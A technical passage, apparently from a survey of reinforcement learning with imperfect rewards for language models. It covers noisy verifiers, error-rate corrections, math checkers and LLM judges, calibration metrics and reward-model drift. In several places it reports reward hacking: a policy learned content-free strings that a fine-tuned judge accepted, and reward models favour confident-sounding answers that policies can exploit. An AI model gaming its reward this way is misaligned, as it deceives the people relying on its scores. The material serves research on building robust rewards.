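Even when errors are random, J alone does not determine how much damage they do. In the two settings with J = 0.3, rejecting 70% of right answers did less damage than accepting 70% of wrong ones. The ratio J/σ accounts for this difference. At a success rate of 12.8%, it is about 1.56 with the false negatives and 0.68 with the false positives, because false positives add far more variance when most answers are wrong. When nearly all answers are right, the ratio is higher for a scorer that accepts some wrong answers but never rejects a right one, but these runs ended long before that stage.

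The random flips depended on nothing in the answer except its correctness, so the experiment tests random errors. The equation allows error rates to change during training, but then it gives only the current direction. With an exploitable error, that direction can be right for hundreds of steps and then reverse.

### Resampled errors and fixed errors

Two papers seem to disagree about how much error training can tolerate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that a model learned almost as well with 20% noise as with none. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that noise reduced performance at every level tested.

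In the main experiment of Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B learned to solve 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the fraction of tests passed. Each time a problem came up, the policy wrote 16 answers, and with probability p the experimenters inverted every test result in the whole group. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. The average advantage is therefore

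E[A′] = (1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

When a problem's rewards are inverted with probability p = 0.2, the expected update is 60% of its normal size and points in the right direction. The inversions were also redrawn each time a problem came up. With 48 problems per step and 260 steps, each problem came up about 33 times, so its rewards were correct about four times as often as they were inverted.

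On 90 held-out problems, the model trained on clean rewards scored 0.890, averaged over two late checkpoints. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than 1 point (0.01), and 30% noise lowered it by 2 points. At 40% noise the best score was 8 points lower, and at 50%, where J is 0, it was 30 points lower. The model still improved somewhat at 50%, perhaps because the noise never inverted a separate penalty for failing to produce a code block. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

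Inverting a whole group is also an unusually mild form of noise. At the same 10% rate, Plesner and colleagues tried inverting the results of individual answers, which disturbs the comparison between answers within a group. This lowered the best score for Qwen3 8B from 0.900 to 0.864, while inverting whole groups lowered it to 0.891 and flipping single test results independently lowered it to 0.854. The answer-level and test-level settings had only two runs each, but whole-group noise also did less harm than answer-level noise in a second model, GLM4 9B.

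Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with LLM judges that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then declined, even though the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller one accepted were wrong. The decline looks like overoptimization, although they did not identify what the policy was exploiting and did only one training run with each judge.

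Zhu and Kang studied errors that stay the same. They began with mathematics problems from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), whose reference answers were supposedly wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. Earlier results with this dataset had suggested that models could learn well even when every label was incorrect, but 8 of the 20 labels that Zhu and Kang inspected were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases a program had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They then checked the dataset more fully with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic equivalence program, a GPT-5 judge and manual inspection, which removed 16.4% of it and left 12,769 problems with incorrect labels.

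Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on these labels was 9.0% less accurate on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than the same model trained on correct labels. It was 10.0% less accurate on AIME problems and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. During training the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones, because the wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make.

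Training on random integers as labels did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. GRPO's normalization may be part of the reason. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match a random label, it gets an advantage of +3.9, the same as if it were the only correct answer.

The results are compatible because the errors are of different kinds. When Plesner and colleagues invert a problem's rewards 20% of the time, J for that problem is 0.6, and repeating the problem averages out the noise. If the answer key is wrong, however, the right answer always earns 0 and one particular wrong answer always earns 1. J is then negative whenever the policy writes that wrong answer, and each repetition reinforces the mistake.

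The noise percentages in the two papers also measure different things. If rewards are inverted for half the groups, the rewards for any problem give no information about correctness on average, but if half the problems have wrong labels, the other half still give perfect rewards. This may explain why GRPO variants trained by Zhu and Kang with half the labels wrong finished only 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean data, whereas inverting half the groups led to a 30-point drop for Plesner and colleagues.

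The two papers differ over which errors are realistic. Zhu and Kang argue that independent noise is a poor model of practice, because checkers are usually deterministic and a wrong reference answer stays wrong. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments do not include persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors that people made. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The claim in the title *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* is therefore supported only for errors that vary from one encounter to the next, and it does not justify leaving an answer key uncorrected.

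### Correcting for known error rates

A team that knows how often its scorer errs can try to compensate in the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Both assume that every wrong answer has the same chance ρ₀ of being accepted (the FPR) and every right answer has the same chance ρ₁ of being rejected (the false negative rate), so J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

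The backward correction estimates the true reward from the observed reward r:

r̂ = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

For the judge in the worked example, ρ₀ is 0.10 and ρ₁ is 0.08, so J is 0.82. An accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.82, or about 1.10, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.82, or about −0.12. A right answer averages 0.92 × 1.10 − 0.08 × 0.12 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.10 × 1.10 − 0.90 × 0.12 = 0, so the correction restores the true rewards on average. But it divides by J, so when J is 0.1 it makes every difference in reward ten times larger, including those caused by noise.

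The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so applying it before normalization in GRPO would leave the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards directly in the update, in place of the normalized advantages.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives each accepted answer a weight of ρ₁ and each rejected answer a weight of ρ₁ − 1, and the policy update uses these weights as advantages. For the checker in the worked example, with ρ₁ = 0.14, the weights are +0.14 and −0.86. A right answer gets an average weight of 0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.86 = 0, while a wrong answer gets 0.005 × 0.14 − 0.995 × 0.86 = −0.855, which is −J. On average, the update therefore acts only on wrong answers, making them less likely. Because probabilities must add up to 1, right answers become more likely by the same amount, and the expected update points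 in the same direction as it would with perfect rewards. The correction doesn't divide by J, so it doesn't magnify the noise.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small LLM judge. Suppose a checker accepts 430 of 1,000 answers and rejects 570. If the judge re-examines 57 of the rejected answers and overturns 7 verdicts, about 70 of the 570 were probably right. The estimated false negative rate is then 70/(430 + 70), or 14%. This calculation assumes that the judge's reversals are correct and that the checker's false positives are negligible.

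In their mathematics experiments, both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and the forward version was more stable under heavy noise. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong labels, giving it the true noise rate. It did not consistently beat plain GRPO when half the mathematics labels were wrong, and on the uncorrected BIRD data it performed 5.1% to 16.3% worse than training on the corrected data.

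The failure follows from the formula, which always gives accepted answers a higher weight than rejected ones. If a problem's label is wrong, a wrong answer that matches the label still gets the higher weight. An average error rate doesn't show which problems have bad labels. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when error rates vary with the content, their formulas correct an average and leave some bias, although they report that the methods held up in tests with such errors. This kind of correction also cannot stop a policy from exploiting a judge, because the exploited error is concentrated in a few answers and grows during the run.

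### Checkers and judges in mathematics

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues measure the errors made by scorers in use and track how those errors affect training. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

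They first tested three widely used checkers on the answers of a strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was above 99% in every case but one, where it was 98.8%. Recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted, was lower. The simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, averaged 86%, the figure used for the checker in the worked example. A more elaborate one from Hugging Face, which interprets mathematical notation, averaged 93%. On the most challenging dataset, Skywork-OR1, the recall of these two checkers fell to 78% and 88%. On questions from wider fields such as physics and finance, none of the three accepted more than 58% of the correct answers.

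Recall was also lower for stronger models. The Hugging Face checker accepted an average of 92% of the right answers from models that reason at length, well below its figure for weaker models. Strong models solve harder questions, whose answers are often complicated expressions with many equivalent forms. In one case, the reference answer used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the checker rejected a model's answer that wrote out the formula. A fixed checker can therefore become less accurate as the policy improves.

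These errors are systematic, but the policy can gain little by exploiting them. At most, it can learn to write answers in notation the checker accepts. The main harm is lost training signal, because the policy learns nothing from a question if the checker rejects every right answer to it.

An LLM judge can recover some of these answers. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid scorer, a judge with access to the reference answer re-examines only the answers that the checker has rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on one of the four datasets and compared the best checkpoint of each run across six mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 41.0% before training, 55.0% after training with the Hugging Face checker alone, and 57.3% with a hybrid that added an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge. The gain of 2.3 points took 25.7% more training time, and training longer with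 the checker alone did not match the hybrid's score.

To improve the judge, Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same small model on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. On answers that the checker had rejected, the judge's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, so it was better by these static measures.

The fine-tuned judge did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while those from GPT-4o, a trusted scorer hidden from the policy, fell steeply. The policy had found strings with no mathematical content that the judge accepted as correct. Even the best checkpoint, from before the collapse, averaged 55.6%, barely above the result with the checker alone. On Skywork-OR1, the policy reached 55.5% with the judge and 58.7% with the checker. On the wider set of subjects, the policy trained with the judge finished slightly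 below its starting point.

A static test could not have predicted this, because it measures errors on answers from ordinary models. Those answers almost never contained the strings that broke the judge, so the strings hardly affected its measured precision. Once the policy learned to produce them, they made up a growing share of what the judge scored.

The result also weakens DeepSeek's view that comparison with a reference answer is a robust defence against reward hacking, because the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge even though the judge was given the reference answer. However, that judge was far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used as the judge for such comparisons.

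Judges that were easy to fool did not always lead to hacking. When Huang and colleagues tested the judges directly with fake answers, the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted more than 20% of several kinds, yet the policy trained with it showed no sign of hacking. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaws. If so, the judge's errors were systematic, and a stronger policy might have exploited them. Another fine-tuned judge, general-verifier, accepted up to 28.5% of some kinds of fake answer, but training with it on Skywork-OR1 gave an average score of 60.6%, compared with 58.7% for training with the checker.

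Discriminative judges, unlike the generative judges described so far, give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Two of them, xVerify models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of fake answer. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A discriminative judge writes no reasoning that a fake answer could steer, and training only on right-or-wrong verdicts may also teach it to ignore superficial features of the answer.

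Size helped less consistently. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the fake answers on average, but the mathematics version of the same model accepted 12.0%.

The 3-billion-parameter xVerify model also stayed reliable in training. Its rewards remained within 0.004 of the trusted scorer's throughout the run, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint with the untuned judge. This was one run with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and a stronger policy might still find flaws to exploit. But the run shows that a learned model can credit correct answers that a checker wrongly rejects without being hacked, at least over 550 steps, when it only has to judge whether an answer matches a reference.

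## Calibration of reward scores

A learned reward can rank answers correctly and still be miscalibrated. For example, if only half of the answers that a judge scores 0.8 are correct, the score overstates their probability of being correct, even though they may well be better than the answers it scores 0.6.

### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

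ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If half the answers have a mean score of 0.8 and 60% of them are correct, while the other half have a mean score of 0.3 and 30% are correct, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

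Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A wrong answer scored 0.8 adds 0.64 to the sum of squared errors, and a right one adds 0.04. If 80% of the answers in a set are right, scoring them all 0.8 gives a Brier score of 0.16, and any other constant score gives a higher one. For both measures, lower is better.

A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A judge can have perfect ranking with poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose two hypothetical judges score a set of answers, half of which are right. The first gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.90, so its AUROC is 1, but its scores for wrong answers are far too high. The second gives every answer 0.5, which matches the share that are right, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

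| | Scores of 0.99 and 0.90 | Constant score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.445 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.405 | 0.25 |
| GRPO advantages, right and wrong | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

Both calibration measures favour the constant judge, which teaches the policy nothing. The other judge produces the same advantages as a perfect checker, because GRPO's normalization stretches the gap of 0.09 to full size. (Its ECE would be 0.455 if 0.90 and 0.99 fell into separate bins, a small example of how the measure depends on the binning.)

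The first judge's scores are also easy to correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. Mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0 therefore reduces the Brier score to 0 while preserving the order of the answers. A constant score can't be corrected this way, because any function of it gives right and wrong answers the same value.

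The Brier score mixes the two properties, but it can be split into three terms, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) does:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution measures how well the scores separate answers with different success rates, and uncertainty is p(1 − p) for an overall success rate of p. Reliability − resolution + uncertainty is 0.405 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.405 for the first judge and 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for the constant judge.

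In practice, too, poorly calibrated forecasts can rank problems usefully. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's forecasts of its own success with its results on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of settling a conjecture, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time, and far worse than the 0.09 for forecasting 10.3% every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts were of some use for choosing which problems to try.

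GRPO removes only distortions that shift all the scores in a group by the same amount or scale them by the same factor. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests for some other distortions with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives red 5, green 2 and brown 1. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but green falls below the group's mean and gets an advantage of −0.39, so the update makes a right answer less likely. To do well on these questions, a reward model must leave a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

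### The per-prompt offset

Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have a further problem, which comes from the training loss. Labelers normally compare answers to the same prompt. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and add to it any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The loss becomes

−log σ([r(x, chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)]) = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

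which is the loss without c(x). A single shift of all the scores, like OpenAI's for InstructGPT, does not settle c(x), because every prompt has an offset of its own, and the comparisons contain no information about it.

A single reward score has no meaning as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so any use that needs a probability requires a separate calibration step. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the logistic function to the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, without calibrating them first. The resulting "probability" of a correct answer was 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47.

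The offset does no harm when the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt. GRPO and RLOO subtract a group average that contains the same c(x), so it cancels. The offset also doesn't affect which of several answers to one prompt scores highest. In PPO, the value model sees the prompt and can learn the offset, but any error in its prediction enters the advantage.

A reward model that ranks the answers to each prompt correctly can still cause errors when its scores are compared across prompts. Suppose it scores the right and wrong answers to prompt A at 4 and 3, and those to prompt B at −1 and −2. If a team keeps every answer that scores above 0 for supervised training, it keeps the wrong answer to A and discards the right answer to B. A baseline averaged over a batch of prompts causes a similar error, because it gives positive advantages to both answers to A and negative ones to both answers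 to B.

Combining a checker's verdicts with a reward model's scores can reward wrong answers more than right ones. If every answer in a group gets the sum of the two, the offset cancels, but the units may not match. A wrong answer that the reward model scores 2 points above a right one gets the higher total, even though the checker gives the right answer 1 point. If only some answers get the learned score, the offset no longer cancels. Suppose a team gives 1 to the answers a checker accepts and sends the rejected ones to a reward model. The wrong answer to prompt A then gets 3, three times as much as a right one.

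A classifier trained on right-or-wrong labels avoids the problem because its loss depends on each score individually. Comparing answers to different prompts would also fix the offsets relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and shows that comparing across prompts can make labels more accurate because quality differences tend to be larger. But labelers would then have to compare answers to unrelated tasks, such as a good poem and a mediocre proof.

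### Overconfident judges

LLM judges that give probabilities of correctness do not have this offset, but their probabilities are usually too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on the 350 answer pairs of JudgeBench, each with one correct and one subtly wrong answer. Each judge picked the better answer and stated its confidence. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate judge at 77.4%, had an ECE of 0.12. Ten of the 14 models had a Brier score above 0.25, so they would have scored better by always stating 50% confidence.

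How the model was asked for its confidence was not the main cause of the miscalibration. When Tian and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence by how often it repeated its choice in ten attempts, the ECE was 0.47, and when they used the probabilities of the answer tokens, it was 0.45. Reading the model's internal state more directly may work better. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) had almost no calibration error on the model's own reasoning, while the model's stated confidence was systematically too high and separated right from wrong less well.

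Newer models have improved unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions. It measured their confidence in their own answers, not in their judgements of other answers. Two models had lower (better) Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

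A few labels can correct much of this overconfidence, at least on the kind of data they come from. Platt scaling replaces a probability p with

σ(a · logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and a and b are fitted to labelled examples. Temperature scaling is simpler, with one parameter that only stretches or compresses the logit.

Afrin and Shihab tested whether calibration fitted on one task carries over to another. Eight small judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, scored answers in eight domains, from school mathematics to summarization. Their raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier judge in the study, had 0.232, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. When they fitted Platt scaling in one domain and applied it in another, the Brier score got worse in 34% of 448 transfers. With 16 labels from the new domain, it got worse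 in only 12%, and temperature scaling with the same 16 labels lowered that to 9%. Each domain had only 40 answers, so the results of single transfers are noisy.

They also prove that every method needs labels from the new domain unless it assumes something about how the domains are related. For example, a judge might score half the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In one domain, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are right, so the calibration is perfect. In another, the rates are reversed, and the ECE is 0.5. The scores and the overall accuracy are the same in both domains, so only labels for individual answers reveal the difference.

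Improving calibration on average can make a fixed threshold work worse. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers that scored at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on other domains pushed too many scores below that threshold, which cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the loss from the resulting decisions from 0.51 to 0.73.

### Overconfidence passed on to the policy

Reward models also tend to favour answers that sound sure. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a reward-model benchmark and added a random confidence score to each, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the high-confidence version of the same answer, whether the answer was good or bad. Any policy that already states its confidence can exploit this systematic error.

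The effect on the policy depends on whether it states its confidence during training. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their figures for Llama3-8B are mixed. The ECE of its stated confidence fell in nine of 12 comparisons, partly because the model became more accurate. The damage is clearer where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

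| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.208 |
| PPO, no confidence in prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 |
| PPO, confidence in some prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 |
| The same, with a corrected reward formula | 77.0% | 0.046 |

In the third row, the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.51, so it no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

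To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it further to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The corrected formula leaves the reward model alone. It removes the statement of confidence s (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), scores the rest of the answer to get r̂, and then computes

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

where m is a running average of past rewards. An answer 1 point above average gains 0.8 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and an answer 1 point below average loses 0.8 for the same statement. High confidence therefore pays only on better answers.

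Because m is an average over many prompts, the per-prompt offset affects the reward again. If a reward model scores every answer to a prompt 3 points too high, they all look better than average and earn more for expressing confidence. The formula still worked well in these tests, and it needed no new labels.

### Training on calibrated probabilities

Agnihotri and Kapoor asked whether a judge with calibrated scores could replace the answer key altogether. Their judge, which comes from their own company, FuturixAI, has about 26 billion parameters. It consists of the language model Qwen3.8-27B with a new output layer that gives a probability for each of several named options instead of writing text. For each response, they asked the judge whether the final answer was correct, with the options "correct" and "incorrect", but gave it no reference answer.

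The reward takes two steps. Models often favour an option because of its position, so the judge answers once with each order of the options and the two probabilities are averaged. If it gives "correct" 0.80 when that option comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, the average is 0.75. Platt scaling then turns this into the reward, with a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, so 0.75 becomes 0.64. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two parameters on 1,024 labelled answers by four other models to competition problems from MATH, and kept them fixed during training. (The abstract speaks of about a hundred labels, which sufficed in offline tests.)

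The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 MATH problems for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the updates depends directly on the gaps between scores. The judge with scores of 0.99 and 0.90 would produce updates about an eleventh as large as a checker's.

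Agnihotri and Kapoor compared five conditions. In the "softmax judge" condition, they took probabilities from the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B's next-token predictions for the option letters and used the same averaging and fitting procedure.

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 72.8% | 863 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 856 |
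| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

Training with a random reward gained 0.65 points, which is within the noise, so reinforcement learning by itself does not explain the improvement. Training with the decision model and training with the answer key gave results that differed by 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.75 to +1.5). Both rewards made the policy reason at greater length, which suggests that the longer answers were not a way of exploiting the decision model.

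Each of the 25,600 training answers was also checked against the answer key, without affecting the reward. These checks measure calibration on-policy, that is, on answers from the policy being trained. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074 for the decision model and 0.141 for the softmax judge, each on the answers from its own run. The decision model's mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign of reward hacking. When one answer in a group of eight was correct, the decision model ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the softmax judge.

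These results show that a learned reward can match an answer key over a short run, but not that calibration was the reason. The softmax judge had twice the decision model's calibration error, yet its policy finished only 1.3 points behind, a difference too small to be reliable with one run per reward. The decision model also ranked answers better, so even a confirmed difference could have come from either ranking or calibration. A run using the decision model's probabilities before Platt scaling would have isolated the effect of the scaling, but none of the five runs did this.

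The set-up also favoured the judge, which was 15 times the size of the policy and could probably solve many of the problems itself. If so, it worked much like an answer key. The test ran for only a hundred steps, whereas the fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues tested did not break down until about step 450. The company was testing its own model, and it used only mathematics problems and one small policy.

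### Hard problems

The judge's probabilities matched the answer key less closely when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these problems, the judge's mean probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Its AUROC was still 0.89, so the problem was mostly calibration rather than ranking.

A change in the success rate alone can produce such an error. In the MATH answers used for the fit, 36% were correct. If only 17% were correct and the judge's evidence were just as reliable, then by Bayes' rule a score that meant a 50% chance of being correct in the first set should now mean about 27%. The parameters a and b are fixed, so they cannot adjust for this. Scores on the full training set were slightly too low, which fits the same explanation, since the policy solved 69% of those problems at least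 half the time.

The reward in this run also gave partial credit for the share of steps before the first error. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with a gap of 1 when scoring with the answer key. The partial credit accounts for much of this difference, which Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute to overconfidence. Wrong answers scored about 0.5 for progress, and the formula multiplies that score by 0.5, so a wrong answer would have earned about 0.25 even if the judge had been certain that it was wrong.

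After 50 steps, the policy reached 75.3% on MATH-500 with the answer key alone, 74.1% without it, and 75.7% with the answer key plus the judge's partial credit. Neither of the last two scores is statistically significantly different from the first.

Scores for single steps were better calibrated. On the 16,548 labelled steps of ProcessBench, which cover both easy and hard problems, the decision model's ECE was 0.073 without any fitting and 0.011 after fitting on 100 labelled solutions. Its F1 for finding the first wrong step fell from 0.82 on school mathematics to about 0.74 on olympiad problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor took the policy's own failed attempts at hard problems and restarted each solution just before and just after the step that the judge had flagged. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time when restarted before the flagged step and 6.9% when restarted after it, whereas restarting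 before or after a randomly chosen step made no difference. The judge therefore locates real errors on hard problems, even though the probability it gives the final answer is too high.

### Benchmark scores and training results

Teams usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of prepared answers. These benchmarks measure how well a model ranks answers to the same prompt, so they can't detect a per-prompt offset or an inflated scale. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average, 84.1, in the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues report, even though its raw scores made poor probabilities.

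The test format also affects which scorer looks better. With 100 calibration labels each, the Skywork model had a lower Brier score than the decision model on RewardBench 2 (0.153 against 0.214). On single answers labelled right or wrong, a format closer to that of reasoning tasks, the decision model ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.71.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. In most of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. To check whether the scores predict practical results, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model on seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the accuracy of its chosen answers was 0.87.

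Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored very low on RewardBench 2 produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, averaging around 60. They conclude that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary for good training but "not sufficient". An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results after training.

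Low reward variance can explain part of this mismatch, and Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch for judges in mathematics. Malik and colleagues identify another cause. When the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO, results dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models brought no improvement. They advise teams to apply a strong reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished model.

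## Why a fixed reward model gets worse as the policy changes

Training a reward model on the policy's own answers avoids the mismatch that Malik and colleagues warn about, but only at the start of the run. Each update changes what the policy writes, while the reward model keeps the parameters it learned from the starting policy's answers. The resulting loss of accuracy is called drift.

Statisticians call the underlying change covariate shift, which means that a model's inputs come from a new distribution but the rule linking each input to its correct label stays the same. This happens to a spam filter when a company installs it in an office that gets different mail. In reinforcement learning, changes in the policy cause the shift, and the reward model's scores determine the shift's direction. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) credits Ziegler and colleagues with describing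 the problem as early as 2019.

The direct measure of drift is on-policy accuracy, the share of the current policy's answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. If this share falls during the run while accuracy on the starting policy's answers stays the same, the reward model has drifted.

The check on old answers rules out changing preferences and label noise as explanations. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that people's preferences can change over time. The correct labels for the old answers then change too, so accuracy falls on both old and new answers. Label noise is present from the beginning, so it limits measured accuracy as much before training as after it.

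Drift can cause overoptimization, in which the policy's true quality falls, but a reward model can lose much of its accuracy while the policy is still improving. Fixed rules can also suffer from covariate shift. For example, mathematics checkers have lower recall on stronger models' answers. But a rule doesn't depend on which answers people labeled.

### An example without noise

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length L in words:

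quality = 1 − ((L − 200)/200)²

Quality peaks at 1 for 200 words and falls to 0 at 400. The starting policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words. The reward model is a straight line through the true quality at the two ends of that range, 0.4375 and 0.9375:

reward = 0.1875 + 0.005 L

Within the training range, the line's error never exceeds 0.0625. Quality rises with length there, so the line orders every training pair correctly. At 400 words, however, it predicts a quality of 2.19 when the true value is 0. It also misorders every pair between 250 and 400 words, because quality falls with length there but the line still scores longer answers higher.

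The true difference in quality between answers of L₁ and L₂ words is (L₂ − L₁)(400 − L₁ − L₂)/40,000. The line therefore ranks a pair correctly when their average length is below 200 words and incorrectly when it is above. The table shows a policy whose answers grow longer, with lengths always spread evenly over a 100-word range.

| Answer length (words) | Mean learned reward | Mean true quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
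|---|---|---|---|
| 50–150 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 100–200 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 100% |
| 125–225 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 88% |
| 150–250 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 200–300 | 1.44 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 300–400 | 1.94 | 0.42 | 0% |

Between the second and fourth rows, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% while true quality still improves. Overoptimization begins only after the fourth row. Real reward models can become this inaccurate too. *D2PO* (2024) reports accuracy of about 50% at some points in a run with a fixed reward model.

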